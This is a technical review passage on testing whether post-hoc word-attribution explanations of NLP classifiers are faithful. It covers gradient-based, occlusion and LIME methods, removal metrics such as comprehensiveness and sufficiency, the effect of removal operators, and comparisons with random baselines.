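# Faithfulness of post-hoc explanations for NLP models: removal, sensitivity and stability tests

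## What it means for an explanation to be faithful to a model

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, produced afterwards without changing the model. In natural language processing (NLP), it usually scores each word of the input by how much that word contributed to the output. The explanation is faithful if the scores reflect how the model reached that output. A modern text classifier computes its output through millions of multiplications and additions. Anyone with the model's files can inspect all of these operations, but nobody can read a word's contribution directly from them, so researchers judge faithfulness by indirect tests.

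Faithfulness tests are needed because explanation methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The tests fall into three families. Removal tests take out the supposedly important words and measure how the model's score changes. Sensitivity tests keep those words but slightly alter their numerical representations, and measure how small an alteration changes the prediction. Stability tests compare the explanations of two inputs that the model scores alike. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, applied all three to the same methods and found that the verdict on a method can vary substantially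 with the test.

### From a sentence to an attribution

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, use the example of a film review fragment, "a sometimes tedious film", which a sentiment classifier has to label negative or positive. Software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), here $x = [x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4]$. The model represents each token by a vector of numbers, its embedding $e(x_i)$. Most of the experiments below use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In its standard version, each vector has 768 entries. The embeddings together form a matrix $e(x)$, which the rest of the model turns into one score per class. The notation $s_y(e(x))$ stands for the score of the predicted class $y$, for instance a probability of 0.9 for "negative".

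An attribution is the list of importance scores that an explanation method returns, one per token. For this fragment, the method might give "tedious" 0.7, "sometimes" −0.1 and the other two words scores near zero, which would mean that "tedious" pushed the model towards "negative" and "sometimes" pulled it back a little. Many tests use only the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, which form a rationale. With $k = 1$, the rationale here is "tedious".

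Because words are discrete, we can't change "tedious" slightly, but we can change its embedding by any small amount and take the derivative of the score with respect to that embedding.

### Six ways of computing the scores

Yin and colleagues compare six established methods, and the same six recur throughout the literature on testing. The simplest is the vanilla gradient, or VaGrad:

$$\text{VaGrad}_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial s_y(e(x))}{\partial e(x_i)} \right\rVert_2$$

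VaGrad is the length of the gradient vector at token $i$. A large value means that moving the token's embedding slightly in the most effective direction would change the model's score a lot. Because a length is never negative, VaGrad doesn't show whether a word supports the prediction or counts against it.

Gradient times input, or GradInp, keeps the sign by taking the dot product of the gradient with the embedding itself:

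$$\text{GradInp}_i = \left( \frac{\partial s_y(e(x))}{\partial e(x_i)} \right)^{\!\top} e(x_i)$$

If the score were a linear function of the embeddings, GradInp would be exactly the amount that the token adds to it. VaGrad and GradInp therefore measure different things. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show this with two investments whose value after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better put into the second investment. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 dollars into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for only 10,000. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution, which describes the effect of small changes, and gradient times input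 a global one, which describes what a feature contributed compared with its absence.

Both methods look only at the slope where the input happens to lie, and the slope there can mislead. Sarpong and Commey give the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Going from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, all of it due to $x$, yet the gradient at 1 is about 0.034, because the curve has flattened out by then. This is gradient saturation. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid it by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $e'$ to the input:

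$$\text{IG}_i = \bigl(e(x_i) - e'_i\bigr)^{\!\top} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_y\bigl(e' + \alpha\,(e(x) - e')\bigr)}{\partial e(x_i)}\, d\alpha$$

The baseline represents the absence of information; for text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest all-zero embeddings. In the saturated example, the integral is 0.993, which is the full change. In general, the scores of all tokens add up to $s_y(e(x)) - s_y(e')$, a property called completeness. The drawback is computing time, since approximating the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

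DeepLIFT, in the "Rescale" version that the comparisons use, reaches a similar quantity in a single backward pass. It runs the baseline through the network, records the activation of every unit, and distributes the difference in output backwards according to how far each unit departs from its recorded value. Ancona and colleagues rewrote it as

$$\text{DeepLIFT}_i = \bigl(e(x_i) - e'_i\bigr)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial^{g} s_y(e(x))}{\partial e(x_i)}, \qquad g = \frac{h(z) - h(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}$$

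where $\partial^g$ is an ordinary derivative except that, at each nonlinear unit $h$, the slope gives way to the average slope between the unit's input under the baseline, $\bar z$, and its input under the actual text, $z$. They found DeepLIFT to be a good and faster approximation of integrated gradients on most of their networks. It broke down on a network that multiplies its internal signals with one another. Sarpong and Commey add attention layers, of which BERT largely consists, to the components for which the equivalence fails.

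The remaining two methods need no gradients. Occlusion replaces one token at a time by a reference value and records the drop:

$$\text{Occlusion}_i = s_y(e(x)) - s_y\bigl(e(x_{[x_i \to \text{ref}]})\bigr)$$

LIME takes many copies of the text with random subsets of words masked, runs the model on all of them, and fits a linear model to the results. With $z_i = 1$ if token $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked, and $x_z$ for the resulting text, it solves

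$$\min_{w} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\Bigl(s_y(e(x_z)) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr)^2 + \Omega(w)$$

and returns the weights $w_i$ as scores. The factor $\pi_x$ gives more influence to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated solutions. The weights are the best linear summary of the model's behaviour near the text, and the summary can be a poor one. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, note that the contributions LIME returns often fail to add up to the model's actual output.

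Most of these differences disappear on a linear model. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion, all with a zero baseline, then return identical scores. They also saw this in practice in a very shallow network trained on film reviews, where each word contributed to the output more or less independently of its context. Conversely, they proved that unless the model behaves linearly, none of these methods can give scores that match the effect of removing each possible group of features, because one number per feature is not enough to describe interactions between features.

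Sarpong and Commey's running example, the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), shows how attribution methods can divide the credit for an interaction differently. Integrated gradients gives each feature ½ when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives all the credit to the second feature when the baseline is (1, 0). Occlusion with zero gives each feature the full value of 1, since setting either one to zero makes the product zero. Each calculation is correct for its own comparison. Methods can therefore disagree without anyone having made a mistake, and a researcher cannot settle the disagreement by checking the code.

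### Faithful and plausible

Some researchers judge explanations by whether the scores make sense to them. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), cited by Ju and colleagues, compared several methods on a restaurant-style review containing the words "used to be my favorite". Only their own method marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, and they took this as evidence that it was better. Other researchers have done the same on a larger scale by comparing attributions with word-level sentiment labels from human annotators.

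Such comparisons measure plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how convincing an explanation is to people. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written justifications will produce convincing ones regardless of how the classifier it accompanies makes its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and believes that it describes how the model reached that prediction.

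A faithful explanation can also look absurd, because models pick up cues that no person would use. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset that pairs each passage with a question and a set of candidate answers. The model answered 65.7% of the development questions correctly. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the same model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases (68.4% of those it had answered correctly and 55.4% of those it had got wrong). With four candidates, as in their printed sample, a random guess would match the original answer 25% of the time. In most of the unchanged cases, the model's confidence fell by less than 0.1.

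In those cases, an attribution that gives the words of the question almost no weight may well be accurate. Someone judging by common sense would reject it and prefer a method that highlights the question, because questions ought to matter. The experiment shows that human reading habits are a poor guide to this model, but not that the model ignores the question when it is present, since a model can use information it could manage without. Ju and colleagues conclude that agreement with human judgement is some evidence for a gradient or erasure method, because such methods see no human annotations and the agreement presumably comes from the model. They also conclude that disagreement does not prove that a method is unfaithful.

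Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also exclude correct answers supplied by humans, since a method has to explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. Nor do they accept user performance as a measure of faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although none of the highlights were faithful. Palikhe and colleagues consider the tension between plausibility and faithfulness to be sharper in large language models, whose size and fluency make it easier to produce a convincing explanation that doesn't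 match what the model computed.

### The assumptions behind the tests

Without human judgement, a test has to compare the explanation with something in the model's behaviour that a faithful explanation should match. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the evaluation literature and found that its tests rely on three assumptions, which are usually left unstated. They set out these assumptions to open them to criticism and do not endorse them.

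The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, so a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter used this reasoning in a 2019 dispute over attention weights, which a model uses to combine information from different tokens. They trained models to imitate the original model's predictions while yielding different explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly require that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs receive identical attributions, and they fault DeepLIFT for violating this. An obvious objection is that a multiplication table and a pocket calculator can agree on every product of two small numbers, yet few people would say they reach the answer in the same way. Removal, sensitivity and stability tests each examine one model at a time, so none of them depends directly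 on this assumption.

Stability tests rest on the prediction assumption, which holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If that is true, a method that gives clearly different explanations for two similar inputs with similar outputs must be wrong about at least one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this works better for refuting a method than for confirming it, since one bad pair is enough to refute it, but confirming it would require testing a vast number of inputs. They also thought such tests were hard to apply to text, where inputs cannot change by small amounts. Yin and colleagues address this by replacing words with synonyms and keeping only the altered inputs for which the model's score barely changes. The weak point is the inference from similar outputs to similar reasoning, which Ju and colleagues dispute.

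Removal tests rely on the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more to the model than others and that each part contributes independently. The first claim justifies deleting the top-scoring words and expecting the prediction to change. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two standard removal scores, formalize this idea. The second claim is much stronger, and Jacovi and Goldberg say they do not necessarily endorse it. Removal tests depend on it because the explanation method scores tokens one by one, while the test removes several together. Suppose a classifier calls a review negative if it contains either "dull" or "tedious", and the review contains both. Deleting only one of the words changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a score of zero and no reason to include either in the rationale, even though deleting both reverses the prediction.

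Ancona and colleagues compared occlusion and integrated gradients on a network that recognises handwritten digits, removing pixels in the order given by each method. At first, removing the pixels ranked by occlusion changed the output faster, but after about 20 removals the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. They concluded that occlusion better captures the effect of each feature in isolation, while integrated gradients better capture the effect of features acting together. The same removal test can therefore favour either method, depending on how many pixels are removed.

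Jacovi and Goldberg did not classify the sensitivity test because they wrote before Yin and colleagues brought it to NLP. It belongs with removal because it also starts from a rationale made up of the highest-scoring tokens, alters only those tokens, and is based on the assumption that they matter more than the rest. It therefore depends on both parts of the linearity assumption. It also requires that a model react most strongly to small changes in the tokens it relies on, which gradient saturation shows can be false. In the example with $1 - e^{-5x}$, the feature is responsible for the whole output, yet a small change to it has almost no effect. In Ancona and colleagues' terms, a removal test measures a global effect and a sensitivity test a local one, and the example of the investor with two accounts showed that the two tests can rank the same features in opposite orders.

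### A matter of degree

All three assumptions hold only roughly, so it is easy to find inputs on which a given method violates one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that much of the literature consisted of papers that construct such a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. They considered this unproductive because the result is known in advance. An explanation simplifies what the model did and by definition loses information, so there will always be inputs on which the explanation and the model differ. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn".

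They would rather know when a method is faithful enough to be useful, and they suggest two ways to measure this. One is to measure the degree of faithfulness for a particular model and task, since a method might fail on question answering but do well on sentiment analysis of film reviews. The other is to measure it for regions of the input space, or for single inputs, so that a user could rely on the explanation of one decision without trusting the method everywhere.

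Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree is sensible, and most later work has done so at least in form, by reporting scores where earlier papers reported refutations. But Jacovi and Goldberg did not say what the scale should be, and left the formal definition as a challenge to the field. Without an agreed unit, researchers can easily treat whatever score they have as the degree of faithfulness. Ju and colleagues warn against this, arguing that pressure to improve on unreliable metrics has distorted the development of new methods. The graded view lowers the standard an explanation has to meet, which is reasonable, but it makes the quality of the metric more important than it was when a single counterexample settled the question.

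### Why every test is a proxy

Attributions on ordinary trained models can't be checked directly against known answers because, as Sarpong and Commey note, no ground-truth attribution exists. Ju and colleagues add that a deep network's calculation is open to inspection but too complicated to follow. There is no agreed way to translate that calculation into one number per word, and the attribution methods are themselves competing proposals for how to do it.

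Sundararajan and colleagues tried to avoid testing by writing down properties that any attribution should have and deriving integrated gradients from them. One such property is that a feature must get a nonzero score if changing it alone from its baseline value changes the output. Axioms of this kind rule out some methods, but someone still has to choose the baseline. Sarpong and Commey also report a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy even a small set of reasonable requirements together, so someone has to decide which requirements to give up.

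Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical evaluation that separated three sources of error: the artificial inputs that the test creates, a model that behaves badly, and an attribution method that behaves badly. The same problem affects every test in use since. Suppose a method names "film" as the most important word in "a sometimes tedious film". The method may be wrong, or the model may have learned a spurious link between the word and bad reviews. To find out, a researcher deletes "film", and the score for "negative" drops sharply. This could be because the model relied on "film", which would support the attribution, or because "a sometimes tedious" breaks off in a way that no phrase in the training data did, and the size of the drop would be the same in either case.

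## Removal tests and the ways of removing a token

Most quantitative comparisons of attribution methods alter words in order of their importance scores, according to the review by Ju and colleagues. The experimenter has to decide how to remove each word. Deleting it shortens the text, while replacing it with a blank symbol or another word keeps the length but adds something the writer never wrote. Each way of removing a token is an operator, and the choice of operator can determine which attribution method scores best.

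### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave removal tests their standard form. Let $s_y(x)$, short for $s_y(e(x))$, be the model's score for the class $y$ that it predicts on the full text $x$. Let $r$ be a rationale and $x \setminus r$ the text without it. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s_y(x) - s_y(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s_y(x) - s_y(r)$$

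Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words the model relied on ought to lower its score. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone ought to produce nearly the same prediction. Suppose a classifier gives "a sometimes tedious film" a score of 0.9 for "negative", the text without "tedious" a score of 0.4, and "tedious" alone a score of 0.85. The rationale "tedious" then has a comprehensiveness of 0.5 and a sufficiency of 0.05, both good. Either measure can be negative, and negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the supposedly important words.

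A rationale can do well on one score and badly on the other. When a review contains both "dull" and "tedious", and the classifier needs only one of them to call the review negative, "tedious" alone has excellent sufficiency but near-zero comprehensiveness.

Someone also has to choose how many of the top-scoring words go into the rationale. One option that DeYoung and colleagues used was the average length of the passages that human annotators had marked in the same dataset. The other was to average over several lengths, an idea they adapted from tests on images:

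$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|} \bigl( s_y(x) - s_y(x \setminus r_k) \bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ contains five sizes, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and $r_k$ is the rationale of the $k$-th size. The name stands for "area over the perturbation curve". If we plot the model's score against the number of words removed, the area above the curve is larger the sooner the score falls. Sufficiency has a similar average. Averaging means the experimenter doesn't have to pick one length, but it can hide a change in which method ranks first, such as the one Ancona and colleagues saw after about 20 pixels. It also does little on short texts, since 1% and 5% of an 18-word sentence are both less than one word.

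DeYoung and colleagues computed these averages for attention weights, gradients, LIME and random rankings. On film reviews, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187, gradients 0.142 and attention 0.129, against 0.058 for random rankings. They also tested e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Keeping randomly chosen words there preserved more of the prediction than keeping the words with the most attention, with a sufficiency of 0.487 for random rankings and 0.583 for attention.

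### The same rationale under two operators

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, illustrate the effect of the removal operator with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". A sentiment model gives it a "positive" score of 0.78, and the rationale is "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting everything else leaves "gorgeous seductive", which scores 0.72. Their second operator, retrieval infill, fills the gaps with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that point to a particular label. The input becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61. The sufficiency of the same two words is therefore 0.06 under deletion and 0.17 under infill.

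To judge whether these are large losses, Basu and Chakraborty relate them to the score for an empty text, which is 0.50 here:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s_y(r) - s_y(\emptyset)}{s_y(x) - s_y(\emptyset)}$$

The normalised score retention (NSR) is the share of the prediction that remains. It is 0.22/0.28, or 79%, under deletion and 0.11/0.28, or 39%, under infill. The test then compares the rationale with 50 random sets of words of the same size, treated in the same way. The rationale's win rate is the share of these sets that it beats, which in the example is 46 of 50 (92%) under deletion and 34 of 50 (68%) under infill.

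The paper labels the first result "faithful" and the second "weakly faithful", although by its own thresholds anything above 60% is faithful. The labels matter less than the drop from 79% to 39%, which neither the model nor the explanation caused. One number reflects how the model scores two adjectives on their own, and the other how it scores them among meaningless filler.

### Texts unlike the training data

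For a classifier trained on complete sentences, "gorgeous seductive" and a review with four out of five words blank are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning that they are unlike anything in the training data. The usual objection is that a drop in the score, such as the one after deleting "film", may only reflect how strange the text has become.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this complaint too weak. They argue that, for a single trained model, the change to the input clearly caused the drop in score. Asking what the model would have predicted if it had seen shortened texts in training means asking about a different model.

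Hase and colleagues' own objection is that readers expect an importance score to reflect how the model learned to treat a word as evidence, but the output on an unfamiliar input depends heavily on accidents of training, such as the model's random starting weights and the settings the developer chose. They call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term borrowed from Jacovi and Goldberg, because it conveys something other than what its readers think it conveys.

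They give an extreme example in which someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary and explains its predictions by replacing the word with BERT's mask symbol. The altered input is always the mask symbol alone, which never occurred in the training data. The importance of "wonderful" is its score minus the mask symbol's score, and nothing in the dictionary determined the mask symbol's score. Two models that agree on every word in the dictionary could therefore give "wonderful" quite different importance. The argument also applies to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which subtract the same kind of score.

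To test how much the operator matters, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and its later variant RoBERTa on two datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels, and SNLI contains the sentence pairs from which e-SNLI derives. They removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens with each of five operators and compared the models' accuracy. Because the removed tokens were the same each time, they attributed any difference to the operator.

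Replacing tokens with the mask symbol or hiding them from the model's attention layers preserved accuracy best. On SST-2, deleting tokens lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than hiding them from attention did, and setting embeddings to zero lowered BERT's by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask symbol did. Marginalisation, which averages the model's predictions over words that a language model proposes for each gap, performed worst, with accuracy regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method.

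That last result is odd if accuracy measures how familiar a text looks, because sensible fillers should look more familiar than mask symbols. But fillers also carry meaning. A language model might fill the gap in "a sometimes ___ film" with "brilliant", which makes an ordinary phrase but is evidence for the other class. The experiment therefore shows that operators have different effects more clearly than it shows which operator stays closest to the training data.

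### A removal test is itself an attribution method

Ju and colleagues object that comprehensiveness is itself an attribution method, so a researcher who uses it to grade other methods measures how closely they agree with it. When the rationale is a single token and the operator is deletion, comprehensiveness equals the attribution that leave-one-out (occlusion by deletion) gives that token. With more tokens, it assigns an importance score to the group. This objection, which they call "logic trap 2", would hold even if every altered text resembled the training data.

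If they are right, a method should do best when the test removes words the same way it does. They checked this on a BERT classifier that was 86.4% accurate on SST-2, using three methods that remove words differently. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn. Marg replaces each word with likely candidates for its position, weighted by their likelihood under BERT. HEDGE repeatedly splits the sentence where its parts interact least, and scores each span by replacing all the other words with padding and measuring how far the prediction lies from the decision boundary.

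Ju and colleagues used two measures. AOPC is the average fall in the model's score, computed here for a single rationale size of 20% of the words. AUC is the area under the curve of the model's score as words are removed, so a low value means the score drops fast. The HEDGE paper had used AOPC with deletion, and the Marg paper had used AUC with replacement words sampled from BERT. Ju and colleagues ran both tests, repeated them with the removal methods swapped, and then added a test that suits HEDGE.

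| Operator and measure | Better if | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, AOPC | higher | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Deletion, AUC | lower | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replacement, AOPC | higher | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Replacement, AUC | lower | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
| Padding, AOPC | higher | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
| Padding, AUC | higher | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

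Leave-one-out scores best in the tests that delete words, and Marg scores best in those that replace them. HEDGE scores worst in all four of these tests, including the one its designers chose, but best in both tests that use padding. A researcher can therefore make any of the three methods come first by choosing how the test removes words.

HEDGE's win is weaker evidence than the other two. For the padding tests, Ju and colleagues padded the words that each method ranked as *unimportant*, which makes the test closer to one of sufficiency. They changed both the operator and the choice of words, so either change could explain the result. They also don't explain how they adapted AOPC, which would normally be low if padding unimportant words left the prediction intact. The values near 1 make sense only as the score that remained after padding. Marg's lead over leave-one-out on AOPC with replacement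 is just 0.013, in a table without error margins. The reversal between deletion and replacement on AUC is much larger and doesn't have these problems.

The same pattern may have influenced DeYoung and colleagues' results. LIME, which itself removes words, had the best comprehensiveness on six of their seven datasets.

A method could optimise the test score directly. Hase and colleagues tried this with random search, which draws rationales at random, runs the test on each and keeps the one with the best result. They limited every method to the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000. On sufficiency, random search beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. On SNLI with ordinary BERT models, keeping only the rationales from random search raised the model's score by 1.5 percentage points, while keeping only LIME's lowered it by 20.0. Only a guided search, which moves from each rationale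 to a neighbouring one, consistently beat random search.

Removal tests are still useful for comparing attribution methods, so Ju and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers should stop using them for this. The fall in a model's score after a deletion is a fact about the model, and someone who wants to know which words a text can lose without changing the prediction needs a method that does well under deletion. But success with one removal operator does not show that a method is faithful in general, because a different operator tests something different about the same model.

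### Comparing with random tokens

Removing words nearly always lowers the score, so even a large fall is hard to interpret without knowing how much removing random words lowers it. DeYoung and colleagues reported averages for random rankings in *ERASER*, although Basu and Chakraborty write as though it offered no such comparison. *ICE* adds a comparison with random sets of the same size on every input, and repeats it under a second removal operator.

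Basu and Chakraborty applied it to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, LFM2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model classified 500 texts from each of four datasets: SST-2, e-SNLI, IMDB (full-length film reviews) and AG News (news articles labelled by topic). The rationale was the top 20% of tokens, ranked either by attention weights averaged over the whole model or by gradients.

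For attention, the seven models and four datasets give 28 settings. The authors counted a win rate above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness, and in 5 of the 28 settings the verdict changed with the operator:

| Model and dataset | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
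| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| LFM2, AG News | 57.0% | 51.1% |

The 44-point gap for Llama 3.2 reverses a comparison between methods. Under deletion, attention (86.4%) scored slightly higher than gradients (83.7%). Under infill, gradients scored almost the same as before (83.4%), but attention fell below random words. A researcher who used only deletion would therefore recommend attention for this model and task, even though infill favors gradients.

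Most of the gaps were much smaller. On the three datasets of shorter texts, win rates under deletion exceeded those under infill by a median of 1.7 points and a mean of 4.6. Excluding Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI lowers the mean to 2.7. On IMDB, infill gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review degrades the text too much, whereas infill preserves its length. They recommend reporting results for both operators and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty.

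Attention and gradient explanations did worse than random words, with a win rate below 50%, in 18 of the 56 deletion settings. Gradients account for 14 of the 18. The reason was obvious in some of the individual cases that Basu and Chakraborty examined. For "gorgeous, witty, seductive", gradients in Llama 3.1 picked out the word "a", and the win rate was 0%.

However, "worse than random" is too strong for many of the 18. Nine had win rates between 45% and 50%, one of them 49.6%, and only two were below 40%. The paper reports confidence intervals of ±2 to ±5.5 points for a few other settings. Several of the 18 are therefore indistinguishable from random, which is still a poor result for an explanation.

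The win rate also depends on the wording of the prompt, which is as incidental a choice as the operator. Basu and Chakraborty asked GPT-2 to classify SST-2 sentences with five differently worded prompts, and the win rate for attention ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. This 29-point range is larger than every operator gap in the 28 settings except the largest.

For BERT, they also report how many individual explanations were significantly better than random. On SST-2, 11.4% of LIME's were, and none of those from integrated gradients, attention or gradients. The zeros are partly a product of the procedure. The $p$-value for an input is

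$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that score at least as well}}{M + 1}$$

With the $M = 100$ random sets used for BERT, $p$ cannot be lower than 1/101, or about 0.0099. The paper then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which guards against false positives across many tests. With 500 inputs and a threshold of 0.10, no input can pass unless at least 50 do. The reported share is therefore either zero or at least 10%, so a method that clearly beat random words on 40 of the 500 inputs could be listed at 0%.

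Basu and Chakraborty compared win rates with raw removal scores in 120 settings where larger models reason step by step and the test removes whole reasoning steps. The verdicts differed in 44% of the settings, and in 92% of those disagreements the verdict was positive by the raw score but not by the win rate. In one, Llama-70B on a set of common-sense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was only 19%, because removing random steps did at least as much damage in most cases. The percentages depend on the 0.5 cutoff they chose for the raw scores, but a score of 0.95 would pass almost any cutoff.

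A comparison with random words corrects only for damage that removing any set of words would cause equally. It doesn't show whether deletion or infill is the right operator, and it can fail completely with an unsuitable one. With GPT-2 on SST-2, replacing words with an "unknown" symbol instead of deleting them cut attention's win rate against random words from 59.8% to 12.9%. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to degenerate outputs. If many of those outputs were identical, their formula would have counted each tie as a loss, which may explain the low win rate.

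### Repairs and what they cost

ROAR ("remove and retrain") makes incomplete texts familiar by training on them. Researchers remove the supposedly important tokens from the data, train a new model on what is left and measure how much worse it performs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, list its drawbacks. ROAR requires a lot of computation because each attribution method and rationale size needs new training runs. The choice of which words to remove can leak the correct label to the new model. Most importantly, the new model is not the one whose explanations are being tested.

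Redundancy in the data causes a further problem for ROAR. If "dull" and "tedious" usually occur together, a retrained model can use either, so removing one does not reduce its performance even when the original model relied on that word. Recursive ROAR, a later version, removes a few tokens at a time and recomputes the importance scores after each removal. This takes more computation, but it lets a word's importance rise once its substitute is gone.

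Hase and colleagues train only once, using what they call Counterfactual Training. They add to each training batch a second copy of every text, with the original label but with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points. On incomplete texts, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the operators they tested, which suggests that much of the operator's influence on accuracy had come from unfamiliar inputs. These accuracy measurements don't show whether leave-one-out and Marg would still swap ranks on such a model.

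Removal scores changed substantially after this training. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the highest comprehensiveness found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues explain that when the remaining text is unfamiliar to the model, it is easier to find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. If so, a large part of the comprehensiveness of ordinary models is an artefact. But a model trained on texts with most of their words missing has also learned to predict from whatever remains, so its confidence should fall less when the words it relies on most are removed. The lower scores may therefore reflect different reasoning as well as a better measurement.

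Madsen and colleagues extended this idea with masked fine-tuning, which leaves half of each batch intact and masks a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each text of the other half. Using RoBERTa on 16 datasets, they found no loss of performance on complete texts, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and some runs of the larger model failed to converge on two synthetic datasets. They also checked whether masked texts had become familiar to the model by comparing its internal activations on them with its activations on masked validation data. Masked texts passed this check consistently only after masked fine-tuning, and even then a few datasets failed when every token was masked. Passing means that the check found no difference, which doesn't prove that there is none.

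They then masked tokens in order of importance, recomputing the scores at each step, and measured the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking. On SST-2, leave-one-out scored 51.6%, integrated gradients 31.8% and the plain gradient 12.2%, while gradient times input was slightly worse than random at −3.7%. A search for the masking order that maximises this measure scored highest, at 56.4%. Madsen and colleagues attribute the success of the methods that mask words to the model's new ability to handle masks. The same ranking would also follow from Ju and colleagues' objection, because the highest-scoring methods remove words exactly as the test does. Masked fine-tuning addresses unfamiliar inputs but not this circularity.

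Both kinds of training help a developer who is willing to train a model in this way and then use it, but not someone who wants to test explanations of a model already in use. Basu and Chakraborty make this point against F-Fidelity, a method by Zheng and colleagues (2025) that, in their description, also fine-tunes the model on altered inputs before the test. They estimate that F-Fidelity takes hours for each setting, compared with minutes for *ICE*, and argue that an audit should examine the model as deployed. Their alternative is to fill gaps with real words, but some of those words carry information about the label. For AG News, their list of excluded words blocked nothing, so words typical of a topic could end up in the filler.

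Other repairs leave the model alone and change the score. Raw removal scores are hard to compare across models because they depend on how confident the model was to begin with. A model that gives a text 0.95 and an empty input 0.50 has much more to lose than one that gives the text 0.60. Carton and colleagues therefore proposed normalised versions in 2020, which Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, adopt:

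$$\text{NC} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\; s_y(x) - s_y(x \setminus r)\bigr)}{s_y(x) - s_y(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{NS} = 1 - \frac{\max\bigl(0,\; s_y(x) - s_y(r)\bigr)}{s_y(x) - s_y(\emptyset)}$$

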